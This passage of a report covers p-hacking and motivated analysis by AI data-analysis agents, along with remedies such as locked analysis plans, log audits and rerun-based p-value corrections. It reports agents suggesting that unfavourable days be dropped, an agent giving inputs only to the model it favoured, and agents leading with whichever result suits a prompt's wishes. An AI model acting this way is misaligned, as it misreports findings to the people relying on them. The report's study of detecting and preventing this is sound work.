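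Some of the best evidence on agents in everyday use comes from the agent mentioned earlier that sometimes suggested dropping unfavourable days. Staff at Meta use it to analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users. Meta's paper *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* reports such advice in "a number of sessions", but doesn't give the number or the total. Some users had asked for help in reaching significance, so these sessions don't show how often the agent would give such advice unprompted.

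To make the agent reliable, Meta designed it so that the language model decides which procedures to run, but conventional code calculates every number it reports. This prevents the agent from inventing an estimate, but it can still choose the wrong days, and an analysis can be p-hacked even when every figure in it is correct.

The same agent was also good at legitimate debugging. When staff asked about an odd metric, it found within ten minutes that the system was counting some data twice on days when versions of an experiment rotated. Like the p-hacking sessions, this investigation singled out particular days, but for a reason that anyone could verify independently of the result. Meta's team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows and for exclusions that someone added after seeing the results.

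They also point out that time used to limit this kind of search. An analyst needed hours to try another metric or time window, while the agent needs seconds. Even if agents are no more inclined to p-hack than people, faster searches will produce more false positives unless something else limits them.

Researchers can also look for selection on a larger scale, in finished papers. Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* describes a blog post whose author collected 651 economics papers that AI agents at the Social Catalyst Lab had written without human guidance. The agents had estimated the effects of real programmes from real data. The post's title is a question about whether the agents p-hack, and its author used OpenAI's models to analyse the papers, mainly for how they present their findings.

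A paper is weaker evidence than a trace on this point, because it omits whatever the agent dropped. With only the papers, researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as an unusual number of p-values just below 0.05. That pattern would suggest selection somewhere in a large collection of papers, but wouldn't identify the papers affected. The absence of the pattern would prove little, since an agent that searches until it finds a very small p-value leaves no cluster near the threshold. Researchers could use the 651 traces to count the specifications the agents ran and compare them with those they reported.

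### How reliable the labels are

People can't read hundreds of long traces closely, so both large studies rely on a language model to label them. The usual way to check such labels is to compare them with human ones, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

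Fei and colleagues' judge agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.75 on 50 traces, compared with 0.85 among the experts. The experts had also marked about 85% of the failures it reported, and it found 81% of the failures they marked. A model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, reached a kappa of 0.53. Many failures become visible only when the judge can compare the report with the code and the data.

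These figures are encouraging, but they average over all 45 patterns. Fei and colleagues give no separate figure for confirmation bias, and they are less confident in labels that require judging the agent's reasoning, including the label for unfixed flaws. The experts had also used the same 50 traces to refine the definitions, so agreement on other traces may be lower.

The check on Ríos-García and colleagues' labels is harder to interpret. Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 traces and agreed with the language model on 95.7% of them. They agreed with one another on 92.6%, but their kappa was only 0.07 because they approved almost every label. Two reviewers who each approved a random 96% of the labels would agree 92% of the time by chance. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.85.

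Neither version helps much in judging the 68%. A piece of evidence counts as unused when the model draws no link from it to a later judgement or hypothesis, and experts who check the existing links for mistakes may not notice a missing one. The model also read each trace in short sections, with instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of, so it may have missed cases where an agent used a result much later, which would make the 68% too high.

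### Why a trace can't settle the motive

Even with perfect labels, a trace shows only what an agent did. Another of Fei and colleagues' agents, running on MiniMax M3, compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network, but gave only the simple model recent values of the quantity they were forecasting. The simple model's average error was 6%, against 49% for the network, and the agent concluded that complex models were unnecessary. The agent later found that the value from an hour earlier was the most important input.

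The code shows that the comparison was unfair, and a comment in it confirms that the agent deliberately gave those inputs only to the simple model. The agent may have wanted the simple model to win, or it may have assumed that this type of network, designed for sequences, didn't need the inputs. The trace is consistent with both explanations, and the agent's own account wouldn't establish which is right.

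Collecting more traces helps only if researchers compare how agents treat welcome and unwelcome results of similar quality. Neither of the two large studies made this comparison. They counted how often agents ignored evidence or left flaws in place, and a careless agent would do both without favouring any answer.

Researchers can, however, use a trace to find the right moment for an experiment. They could copy the MiniMax agent's session up to the point where the agent read the forecast errors, then swap the two errors in half of the copies. If the agents noticed the missing inputs much more often when the simple model had the larger error, that would be evidence of motivated analysis. If they overlooked the problem equally often, the unfair comparison was probably just a mistake.

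## Analysis plans fixed before the data are seen

A preregistered plan records analysis decisions before the agent opens the data. If an agent decides to drop two holiday weeks before it has seen any sales figures, the effect on the estimate can't have influenced that decision. If it decides afterward, nobody can tell from a log whether the effect was the reason.

As Gunsilius and colleagues put it, the reader of a reported analysis $q$ needs a p-value that is valid given that the agent chose $q$. If the agent makes its choice $Q$ with no information about the data $D$, the two are independent and the condition drops out:

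$$\Pr(p_q(D)\le\alpha\mid Q=q)=\Pr(p_q(D)\le\alpha)\le\alpha.$$

When the analysis plan is fixed before the data are seen, the reader can accept the p-value as reported without knowing anything about the agent's leanings. But as Gunsilius and colleagues point out, fixing the plan also removes the flexibility that makes agents useful as analysts.

A plan doesn't make the analysis good. An agent that knows which method is most likely to give a favoured answer can plan to use that method. In the immigration surveys, for example, stock measures usually give negative estimates, so an honest plan to use them would probably produce a negative estimate. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder but argues that it leaves researchers' incentives unchanged and results just as fragile.

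Philosophers also disagree about what readers can learn from a plan. In Deborah Mayo's account, a test of a claim is severe if it would probably have exposed the claim as false had it been false. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends preregistration because it allows more severe tests, even on data that already exist. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, objects that on Mayo's account this benefit disappears if the analyst is allowed to deviate from the plan. The objection is strongest against plans that allow deviations for any good reason, since an analyst can justify almost any deviation.

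### The record among human researchers

The largest study of whether preregistration reduces p-hacking comes from economics. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomised trials. They looked for an excess of results just past the significance threshold, a typical sign of p-hacking. Results from registered trials were no less likely than those from unregistered trials to fall just on the significant side (a difference of 1.8 percentage points, p = 0.51).

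Registering a trial in economics often means little more than announcing it. Among registered trials, the share of results just past the threshold for statistical significance was about 10 percentage points lower in those with a full analysis plan. Publication bias was also lower. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one when the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when it didn't.

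The plans may not account for all of the reduction in p-hacking, because researchers chose whether to write one, and those who did may have been more careful and p-hacked less anyway. The measure of a plan was also crude, since Brodeur and colleagues counted any attached write-up as a complete plan if the researchers had registered it before the trial ended.

In two other fields, preregistered studies reported significant results less often, but the size of the gap differed. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found that 16% of results in preregistered parapsychology studies were significant, compared with 46.6% in other experiments from the same period. If psychic powers don't exist, nearly all of these significant results are false positives, and the lower rate is an improvement. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reports a smaller gap. Of the 26 preregistered studies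 it covers, 81% found at least one significant association, compared with 97% of the other 489.

But *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies without preregistration, and found that the preregistered studies had neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects. Pairing related studies should remove some differences in subject matter, and those differences could explain part of the gaps found in cruder comparisons. None of these comparisons assigned preregistration at random, so its effect on p-hacking remains uncertain. The economics result suggests, though, that a detailed plan helps more than registration alone.

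Vague and broken plans are common enough to explain a weak effect. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco et al., 2025) checked 100 preregistered meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The typical plan covered 13 of 23 key decisions. All 100 articles departed from their plans, with a median of nine deviations, eight of them undisclosed. Like an agent rechecking a result, meta-analysts write their plans when the results they work with already exist.

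*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of its small sample of articles either followed the plan or disclosed every deviation. An earlier check of articles in *Psychological Science* put the figure at 18%. According to *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of 201 preregistered articles found that only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration.

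A public analysis plan is useful even when researchers don't follow it. The blog post *It's Ariely time* (2024) discusses a psychology paper whose abstract calls the study "pre-registered", although its statistical evidence doesn't come from the registered plan. Readers could see the mismatch because the plan was online. When an agent does the analysis, a program could check the agent's code against the plan on every run.

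### A plan for the coffee recheck

The coffee agent has already seen the results from the first 40 shops, so it can no longer write a blind plan for those data. Suppose the chain picks 40 new shops at random, gives them the discount for eight weeks and keeps 160 others at full price. A fresh agent could work under a plan that begins with the estimand, the quantity the analysis has to estimate.

| Item | What the plan fixes | Stage it constrains |
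|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Average percentage change in packs of coffee sold per week that the discount causes in the 40 new shops | Search |
| Exclusions | Drop a shop's week only if the till log shows a closure or recording fault. Keep holiday weeks | Search |
| Primary specification | Fit the single model given below to the eight weeks before the discount and the eight weeks during it. List every other model as exploratory | Search and selection |
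| Decision rule | "Confirmed" if the whole 95% interval lies above a 2% rise, "not confirmed" if it all lies below 2%, and "undecided" otherwise | Verdict |
| Permitted deviations | Correct only faults that someone can verify without knowing the estimate. Log each one and report the estimate with and without it | Search and selection |
| Timestamp | A registry that neither agent nor manager controls stores the plan, the prompt, the model version and the time | All three, by letting others check |
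| Data access | The agent can open the sales files only after the registry has locked the plan | Search |

The primary specification for shop $s$ in week $w$ is

$$\log(\text{packs}_{sw})=a_s+b_w+\beta\,\text{discount}_{sw}+\varepsilon_{sw}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the shop's usual level of sales, and $b_w$ captures anything that affects all shops in the same week, such as a public holiday. The variable $\text{discount}_{sw}$ is 1 when the shop has the discount and 0 otherwise, and the estimated percentage change is $100(e^{\beta}-1)$. The standard error has to account for the similarity between weeks from the same shop.

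The 2% in the decision rule is the smallest rise in sales that the manager would care about. If the discount raises sales by 4% and the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, the rule gives "confirmed" 82% of the time and "undecided" nearly all the rest. If the discount has no effect, the rule gives "not confirmed" 82% of the time. With a standard error twice as large, a real 4% rise would lead to "undecided" in 70% of cases. "Undecided" is the right answer for data this noisy, but an agent without that option might have settled on one of the other two.

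Under these rules, the original recheck could not have ended in "confirmed". Its first regression, which allowed for each shop's usual sales, gave a rise of 0.5%, and an estimate below 2% can't lead to "confirmed", whatever its interval. The agent could still have tried dropping the holidays and changing the comparison group, but it would have had to list those results as exploratory.

An agent can still ignore the plan. Only the data lock and the registry work without the agent's cooperation, so the decision rule should be a few lines of ordinary code that turn the interval into a verdict. The title of the preprint *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* makes a similar point. Writing the full analysis code in advance is tedious for people, but an agent can do it in minutes and test it on made-up sales figures.

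### What happened when agents wrote plans

Alizadeh and colleagues had every agent write a plan of up to 750 words before testing whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They then compared the number of models implied by each plan with the number the agent ran, and did the same for 20 human teams.

| Group | Models planned, on average | Models run, relative to the plan |
|---|---|---|
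| Human teams | 9.8 | 1.8 times as many |
| Claude Code | 20.3 | 2.6 times as many |
| Codex | 18.6 | About as many |

Claude Code seems to have departed furthest from its plans, but the count of planned models is rough. It multiplies the number of outcomes in the plan by the number of immigration measures, which leaves out other checks that Claude Code planned. Nine in ten of its plans included refitting the models with one country removed at a time, and all of them included comparing different sources of immigration data, so many of the extra models may have been planned. Codex's average overstates how closely it followed its plans, because individual runs produced anything from 2 to 58 estimates against plans for 14 to 21.

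More important for a recheck, the plans clearly didn't limit the verdicts enough. Even after writing a plan, Claude Code usually declared support when told to seek it. This was partly because the instructions didn't require a decision rule, though they listed other things a plan had to specify, from the choice of countries to the sensitivity analyses. Claude Code often added a decision rule anyway, but less often when told to seek support.

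Claude Code also quoted its rules less often when told to seek support. Ten of its 20 neutral conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but only two did with that instruction. Eight runs with the instruction had a rule, so at least six of them reached a conclusion without quoting it. A written rule was not enough to keep Claude Code's verdicts steady. Codex's verdicts barely moved, even though none of its neutral plans and only three of its plans with the instruction had an explicit rule.

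These comparisons can't measure the effect of planning, because every run included a plan and the agents chose whether to include a rule. Each agent also wrote its plan after reading the instruction to seek support, so the pressure could have shaped the plan. A better experiment would give some agents a locked plan based on a neutral question, leave others without one, and then put both groups under the same pressure.

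In Liu's forecasting experiment, adding one sentence about significance sharply cut false positives. This experiment comes closer to testing an imposed rule, but the agents still applied the rule themselves.

### Taking the verdict away from the agent

The brain-imaging system in *CONFIRM* enforces its plans. A language model turns a question into a plan with fixed fields, including the effect to test, its expected direction, the patient groups, the control variables and the pass criteria. The system locks the plan before reading any outcome data and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. From then on, ordinary programs run the analysis and determine the verdict. The language model only writes the summary, and another program removes any number from it that doesn't match the results.

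The system also corrects for the number of tests without relying on the agent's own tally. It uses the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, the tests in the agent's log, and the features the programs actually fitted.

To test this, the researchers built 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as patients and healthy people scanned mostly at different sites. *CONFIRM* accepted none of them under the strictest standard and at most 3% under the others. Four other methods, including a language model acting as judge, accepted 23% to 38%. The language models approved most claims with mismatched sites even though the evidence they were given included the mismatch.

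That comparison tests the rules for reaching a verdict, not the benefit of freezing a plan, because all the methods judged the same results from the same frozen plans. It also favors *CONFIRM*, since the flawed claims violate the requirements that *CONFIRM* checks. Claims from the published literature make a fairer test. On those claims, the strictest standard and the language-model judge each accepted 41% of the supported ones, while *CONFIRM* accepted 11% of the unsupported ones and the judge 21%. There were only 19 unsupported claims, so those last two percentages amount to two and four claims.

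*CONFIRM* also handles deviations sensibly. In one case it withheld a claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, because the plan hadn't accounted for different versions of the image-processing software. The model could propose a new plan that added the software version, but it couldn't change the question, the expected direction or the pass criteria, or remove a control variable. The original claim kept its failed verdict, and the revised claim had to pass on separate data, which it did. If the coffee agent finds a real fault in its plan, it could follow the same procedure instead of quietly editing the old plan.

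### Quick looks, secret runs and familiar data

An agent can load a file and run a regression in seconds, so it can peek at the data before writing a plan faster than a human could. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, the prompt forbade any analysis during planning, but the data was in the agent's working folder throughout. A timestamp on the plan wouldn't have revealed a quick look, since the plan would still predate the official analysis.

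An agent's promise to limit its search does not replace an enforced restriction. On the immigration data, Gunsilius and colleagues found that GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as it did overall. *Transparency in epidemiological analyses of cohort data* uses a large Norwegian health study to demonstrate a partial remedy for researchers who reuse existing data. They register the plan before opening the data for the analysis and disclose what they already know from earlier work. Readers must trust researchers to do this, but for an agent, file permissions and a full log can replace some of that trust.

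Secret repetition is harder to prevent. The manager could start 20 fresh agents, have each register and follow an honest plan, and show the board only the run that ended in "confirmed". The registry therefore has to record each run when it starts, including runs that the manager later abandons. A hash alone isn't enough, because it proves that nobody changed a plan but not that it was the only one.

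The model may also know the data already. If a dataset is famous, the agent can write a plan that fits results it remembers from training, without opening a file. For their reproduction tests, Alizadeh and colleagues had three assistants remove titles, authors' names and other clues from the study materials. When Claude Code searched the cleaned folders, it still found names in file paths and links to personal pages. New data, such as the sales of the 40 new shops, are safer because nobody knows them when the agent writes its plan.

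### Plans for studies about agents

The coffee plan binds an agent that analyses data. Some proposals with similar names instead address the many choices made by researchers who study agents, such as which model to test and how to word the prompt. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much these choices matter by simulating an experiment on anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect.

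Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the exclusion rules and how many prompts they tried in pilot runs. Vaccaro offers the simulation as evidence of the problem but doesn't test whether the template reduces it. The record of pilot runs would be useful in a recheck plan too, because it covers the repeated attempts that a final report leaves out.

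In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), a study of the notes that agents write for their successors, the researchers hashed their analysis plan before the first test run, logged every deviation from it and wrote a new plan before each round of follow-up runs. They call the work "pre-specified" rather than preregistered because they didn't file the plan with a public registry.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested a more unusual remedy for researchers who use a language model to take measurements, for instance by labelling texts, and who could adjust the prompt until the labels support their hypothesis. Under the protocol, they settle the prompt on current models, register the prompt and a list of eligible model families, and run the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they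 can't tune the prompt to the model that produces their results.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written, and every "AI" label counted as wrong because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories, where the later day should be the answer half the time. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it did not do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered test on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model to appear, six of seven false findings did not recur.

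The figure for the diaries needs some caution. A set-up counted as a false finding if it favoured the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so 69% of chance findings would disappear on the next model anyway. The reviews have less of this problem because the correct number of AI-written reviews is zero. About a quarter of the false findings from the reviews still survived, far more than the 5% that would pass a planned test on fresh data.

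Using the next model for a recheck would protect against a prompt that the manager had tuned to the current model, but not against a lucky sample.

### Fresh data and hidden answers

Held-out data can expose a result that arose by chance, provided that the agent hasn't used them to choose its analysis. In the *CONFIRM* study, the system wrote and ran 289 plans, then tested the claims again on people it had kept out of the analysis. The effect replicated for 63% of the claims that had passed and 15% of those that had failed. This is some of the best evidence for any of these safeguards, although it doesn't show how much the locked plan contributed compared with the other checks. The chain could get similar protection without running a second discount by setting aside some of its shops before the first analysis.

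Hiding the earlier answer addresses a different source of bias. The agent that writes the coffee plan needs the question, but it doesn't need to be told that a colleague found a 4% rise or that the manager hopes to keep the discount. In Kumaran and colleagues' latitude quiz, hiding the first answer made a model much more likely to change it, and Kohler and colleagues hid published results because their agents had copied them. Nobody has yet tested the effect of hiding an agent's own earlier statistical analysis from it.

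Physicists and others sometimes go further and hide the result from the analyst until the code is final. This is called blind analysis. The coffee agent could write and debug its program on a copy of the data with the discount labels shuffled between shops. It could still find that some tills had counted sales twice, but it couldn't learn whether fixing the fault made the discount look more effective. Human researchers rarely use the method, and none of the 515 studies in *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reported using it.

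### Recording beliefs and trying to refute them

Even with a plan, an agent on a long project will form new hypotheses. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose a registry in which the agent gives each hypothesis a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. Nobody can delete an entry. The agent may call a hypothesis supported once its probability reaches 0.8 and refuted once it falls to 0.2. One hypothesis about crystal structures, for example, started at 0.50 and ended at 0.14 after tests produced evidence against it.

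The agent regularly recorded changes of belief in three runs with the registry and never did in three runs without it. This is unsurprising, because the registry provides a tool for recording them. Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't test whether the agent's conclusions became more accurate or less biased. They noticed that every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Many of these combined earlier hypotheses that had already passed tests, so the support may have been justified. The agent may also have tested the hypotheses it favoured too leniently, which is the main worry about an agent that starts a recheck 90% sure of its own result.

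Fa and Culjak want agents to spend their effort trying to refute claims. Under their "falsification-first" standard, a claim isn't complete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it, and reviewers can use their own agents to try to refute it too. They argue that researchers used to skip such checks because they took too long, and that this excuse no longer works when an agent can run them with little effort.

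They point to POPPER, an existing system in which an agent designs a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. If this holds for each new test given the results so far, the agent can multiply the e-values $E_1, E_2, \dots$ as it goes, and

$$\Pr\big(E_1E_2\cdots E_t\ge 20\ \text{for some } t\big)\le \tfrac{1}{20}.$$

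The agent can then stop at any point and still keep its false positive rate at 5%. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER checked hypotheses as well as expert bioinformaticians did, and in much less time. But it works only with existing databases and can still misread what a significant association means.

For that reason, Fa and Culjak also call for new experiments that could tell rival explanations apart. They haven't tested whether their standard makes agents' conclusions more reliable. In the coffee case, the chain could run such an experiment while the original discount is still running, by ending it in a random half of the 40 shops. If the discount caused the 4% rise, sales in those shops should fall by about 4% relative to the others. If the shops were having a good spring, sales in the two halves should stay level. An agent can design the experiment and write the plan for it, but someone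 at the chain has to change the prices.

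## Checks after the analysis is done

If nobody wrote a plan before the coffee recheck, the manager has to judge it from the finished report and whatever records the agent left. A good statistician reviewing the report would probably notice a wrong formula, but would see nothing odd about dropping two holiday weeks or comparing shops within a region.

Miao and colleagues had reviewers judge the analyses produced by AI agents with assigned beliefs. Each reviewer read the research question, a description of the data and a summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as in a published paper. The reviewer decided whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question. An AI reviewer running on GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). People with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for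 each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). The AI reviewer passed analyses from agents with opposing beliefs at similar rates.

The reviewers reasonably passed these analyses, because they saw only the chosen model and the bias lay in how the agent had searched for and selected it. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures across countries and survey years, so that there was no real effect to find, agents with opposing beliefs still reported effects that differed by 0.008 on average in the analyses that passed review.

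The 86% pass rate overstates the quality of the agents' unaided work, because another agent had already repaired faulty statistical tests before the review. The AI reviewer also agreed with the human majority on only 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), about as often as two reviewers would agree if they passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random. The AI review may therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many analyses experts would accept, but it is a poor guide to which ones they would accept.

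### What the code and the log add

A reviewer who can read the agent's full log can check much more. Bertran and colleagues gave an AI auditor the complete transcript of every run, including the commands, their output and the code. The auditor could check that each reported number came from an actual calculation, which matters because some agents in pilot runs had invented their results. The auditor judged 67% of the 4,946 runs to have passed.

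The auditor rejected 53% of runs under the milder instruction to seek support and 57% under the one that encouraged p-hacking, but only 21% to 23% under the other three prompts. So an auditor with a full log can catch many of the faults that come with open p-hacking. But 43% of the runs encouraged to p-hack still passed, and runs with the confident prompt passed about as often as neutral ones. Among the runs that passed, the prompt still shifted the conclusions.

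A reviewer needs the log as well as the final script. Gunsilius and colleagues examined almost 3,000 runs in which GPT-6-Luna analysed data on the minimum wage. In 98% of them, Luna tried an analysis before writing any script file. Someone who reads only the script will see the chosen model but may not see the others Luna tried.

Even a complete log is hard to interpret. In one run on the immigration surveys, Luna fitted the same regression to six outcomes, described the extra regressions as a "breadth check", and then led with one outcome because "it has the clearest negative estimate". On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked at about 30 results but declined to lead with the strongest because that would overstate the evidence. An auditor who only counted regressions would worry more about Sonnet. But when Gunsilius and colleagues reran both agents many times on altered data, only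 Luna's choice depended on the result.

### Charting decisions that a checklist misses

An auditor using a fixed checklist can record only the decisions the checklist's author thought of. In the football data, about a third of the 1,120 decisions extracted from the agents' analyses fitted none of the categories Bertran and colleagues had drawn up. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that builds its list of decisions from the code instead.

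A language model marks which lines of each script are part of an analytic decision, then links each decision to any sentence in the report that describes it. It treats two decisions as the same option if swapping them wouldn't change what the analysis did. Finally, it groups rival options into forks, where two options are rivals if a competent analyst couldn't do both in a single script. For example, keeping the holiday weeks and dropping them are rival options at one fork, but dropping the holiday weeks and comparing shops within a region belong to separate forks because an analyst can do both.

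Balaji and colleagues applied this tool to 204 analyses of the football data by agents and 19 by human teams. It found 317 forks, most of them rare, and recovered at least ten of the eleven decision points in a codebook that Bertran and colleagues compiled. But that codebook lacked 60% of the most common decision points, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses. The tool also found choices that few people would put on a checklist, such as switching off all software warnings.

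In the comparison of code and reports, someone reading only the report could recover about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and about 53% of those in the human teams' code. By this measure, the agents described their work somewhat better than the human teams did.

Balaji and colleagues also tested which analysis choices went with which results. The agents' choices predicted 29% of the variation in their verdicts, but only 8% of the variation in their estimates. The choice most closely tied to the verdict was how to calculate standard errors, a choice that usually leaves the estimate unchanged. Because the agents weren't randomly assigned their choices, these figures don't prove that any choice caused a verdict.

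Repeated attempts to build the chart from identical inputs produced between about 281 and 317 forks, although two complete builds agreed on all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached. Charting the 223 analyses cost \$804, or about \$3.60 each. Nobody has yet tested whether the chart helps reviewers. The tool works from the final script and the report, so it can miss a specification that the agent tried and deleted.

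An agent's choices can reveal which way its analysis leans. Miao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an immigration estimate was positive from a description of the specification. Given the descriptions for one positive and one negative estimate, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time. The figure would probably be lower for a new agent's work, because the classifier was tested on specifications from the same runs it was trained on, and an agent's successive models often resemble each other.

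### Rerunning the agent to correct its p-value

Since a log can't show whether the agent's choice followed the result, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on different data and use its choices to correct the reported p-value. The method works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value, along with a program that repeats the chosen test.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the program on each. This takes little time, because the agent isn't involved.
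3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into two groups. In the favourable group, the test gives a p-value at least as small as the reported one. In the unfavourable group, it gives a larger one.
4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, analyses each of a few hundred subsamples from both groups.
5. The researcher counts how often the fresh agents choose the same analysis as the original agent.

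If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, its choice doesn't depend on the result and the p-value needs no correction. If it chooses the analysis more often in the favourable group, the reported p-value is too small.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Let $p$ be the reported p-value, $q$ the chosen analysis and $D$ a new dataset with no effect. The corrected p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable among the datasets that would lead the agent to choose $q$:

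$$\Pr(p_q(D)\le p\mid Q=q)=\Pr(p_q(D)\le p)\times\frac{\Pr(Q=q\mid p_q(D)\le p)}{\Pr(Q=q)}=p\times\lambda.$$

The first factor equals $p$ because a sound test gives a p-value of, for example, 0.03 or less in 3% of datasets without an effect. The second factor is the selection multiplier $\lambda$. Suppose the coffee agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and chooses the same analysis 40% of the time when the result is favourable but 20% of the time overall. The multiplier is then $0.40/0.20 = 2$, and the corrected p-value is $2 \times 0.03 = 0.06$.

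The researcher can't read the overall rate straight off the subsamples. If the discount really works, favourable subsamples will be more common than they would be without an effect. The formula therefore weights the two groups as they would occur in data without an effect. If $a_1$ is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis in the favourable group and $a_0$ the rate in the unfavourable group, then

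$$\lambda=\frac{a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0}.$$

If the agent never chooses the analysis in the unfavourable group, the corrected p-value is 1, and the reported result counts for nothing.

Gunsilius and colleagues applied the correction to two of Luna's analyses. In one, a think tank that favours immigration asked Luna to lead with the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. In the other, Luna looked for the most statistically compelling finding in Card and Krueger's minimum-wage data.

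| | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Luna's finding | More immigrants, less support for helping the unemployed | About three more full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant |
| Size of each subsample | 16 of 46 countries | 150 of 410 restaurants |
| Reruns of the agent | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Same analysis, favourable subsamples | 15.8% | 12.6% |
| Same analysis, unfavourable subsamples | 6.4% | 7.2% |
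| Selection multiplier | 2.42 | 1.72 |
| Reported p-value → corrected p-value | 0.012 → 0.030 | 0.025 → 0.043 |

Luna's choice followed the result in both cases. The immigration finding stays significant after the correction, even allowing for chance in the reruns. The minimum-wage finding is borderline, because its corrected p-value could be as high as 0.052 with the same allowance. The immigration finding also went against the think tank's views. All six of Luna's estimates were negative, and it led with the clearest one instead of looking for a positive one.

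The rerun method's correction can be much smaller than an agent's own. GPT-6.1-Sol had raised its minimum-wage p-value to 0.70 to account for the number of tests it counted. The rerun method gives 0.053, because Sol chose that analysis only about twice as often when it looked favourable.

On the simulated employment trials, the correction cut Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5%, but it also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance would have detected the effect 79% of the time, while Luna's corrected finding was significant in 49 of 99 runs. All 49 concerned an outcome that the programme really affected. With 49% power and a 5% false positive rate, the likelihood ratio is about 10, so a significant corrected result would raise the manager's probability from 30% to about 81%. Luna's uncorrected result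 left it at 30%.

### What the correction assumes and costs

The correction depends on several assumptions. The most problematic for a recheck is that the prompt was fixed without regard to the data, because the manager asked for the recheck after reading a result. If the manager would have been satisfied with a rise of 10%, or would have worded the request differently after a fall, the manager's reaction is part of the selection, and rerunning the agent won't reproduce it. One solution would be to fix the request to double-check in advance, so that each rerun includes the first analysis, the same request, and the recheck.

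The agent's selection must also be stable, meaning the multiplier measured on subsamples is about right for the full dataset. This is hard to verify. An effect that stands out in the full data may be invisible in a tenth of it, so the agent may choose differently there. In the coffee study, a tenth of the shops would include only about four with the discount. The researcher would need larger subsamples, but the mathematical guarantee assumes each subsample is a small part of the data.

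The method also needs the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often when it is rerun. In 19 of 99 employment trials, none of the reruns chose the original analysis. The multiplier then can't be estimated, and the method treats the finding as not significant. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" makes this problem worse, while a narrow question about coffee sales should reduce it.

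Gunsilius and colleagues call their next assumption "trust your agent". The program must run the test the agent describes, the description must be accurate, and the agent must correctly judge whether two descriptions match. For the minimum-wage data, they had a stronger model check Luna's matches. The correction also assumes that the chosen test is sound. If the discount shops were already selling more coffee for some other reason, the corrected p-value will be as misleading as the original.

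Most of the cost comes from rerunning the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its program took to run. Gunsilius and colleagues don't give a price, but at the \$1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 1,000 reruns would cost about \$1,700. This is a rough estimate because the tasks and models differ. That is a lot to spend on checking the analysis of one coffee promotion, but very little for a drug trial.

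### How unusual is the reported result?

Instead of changing the data, a reviewer can keep the data and change the analysis. Miao and colleagues proposed the m-value for this purpose. If $K$ defensible analyses of the same data give results $T_1,\dots,T_K$, and the reported result is $t$, the two-sided m-value is

$$m=2\min\left\{\frac{\#\{k:T_k\le t\}}{K},\ \frac{\#\{k:T_k\ge t\}}{K}\right\}.$$

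Suppose there are 200 defensible analyses of the coffee data, and six of them give a rise of 3.8% or more. The agent's estimate of 3.8% then has an m-value of $2\times 6/200=0.06$. Doubling the smaller share, here 6/200, makes the m-value comparable to a two-sided p-value. If an analyst picked one of the 200 at random, its m-value would be below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

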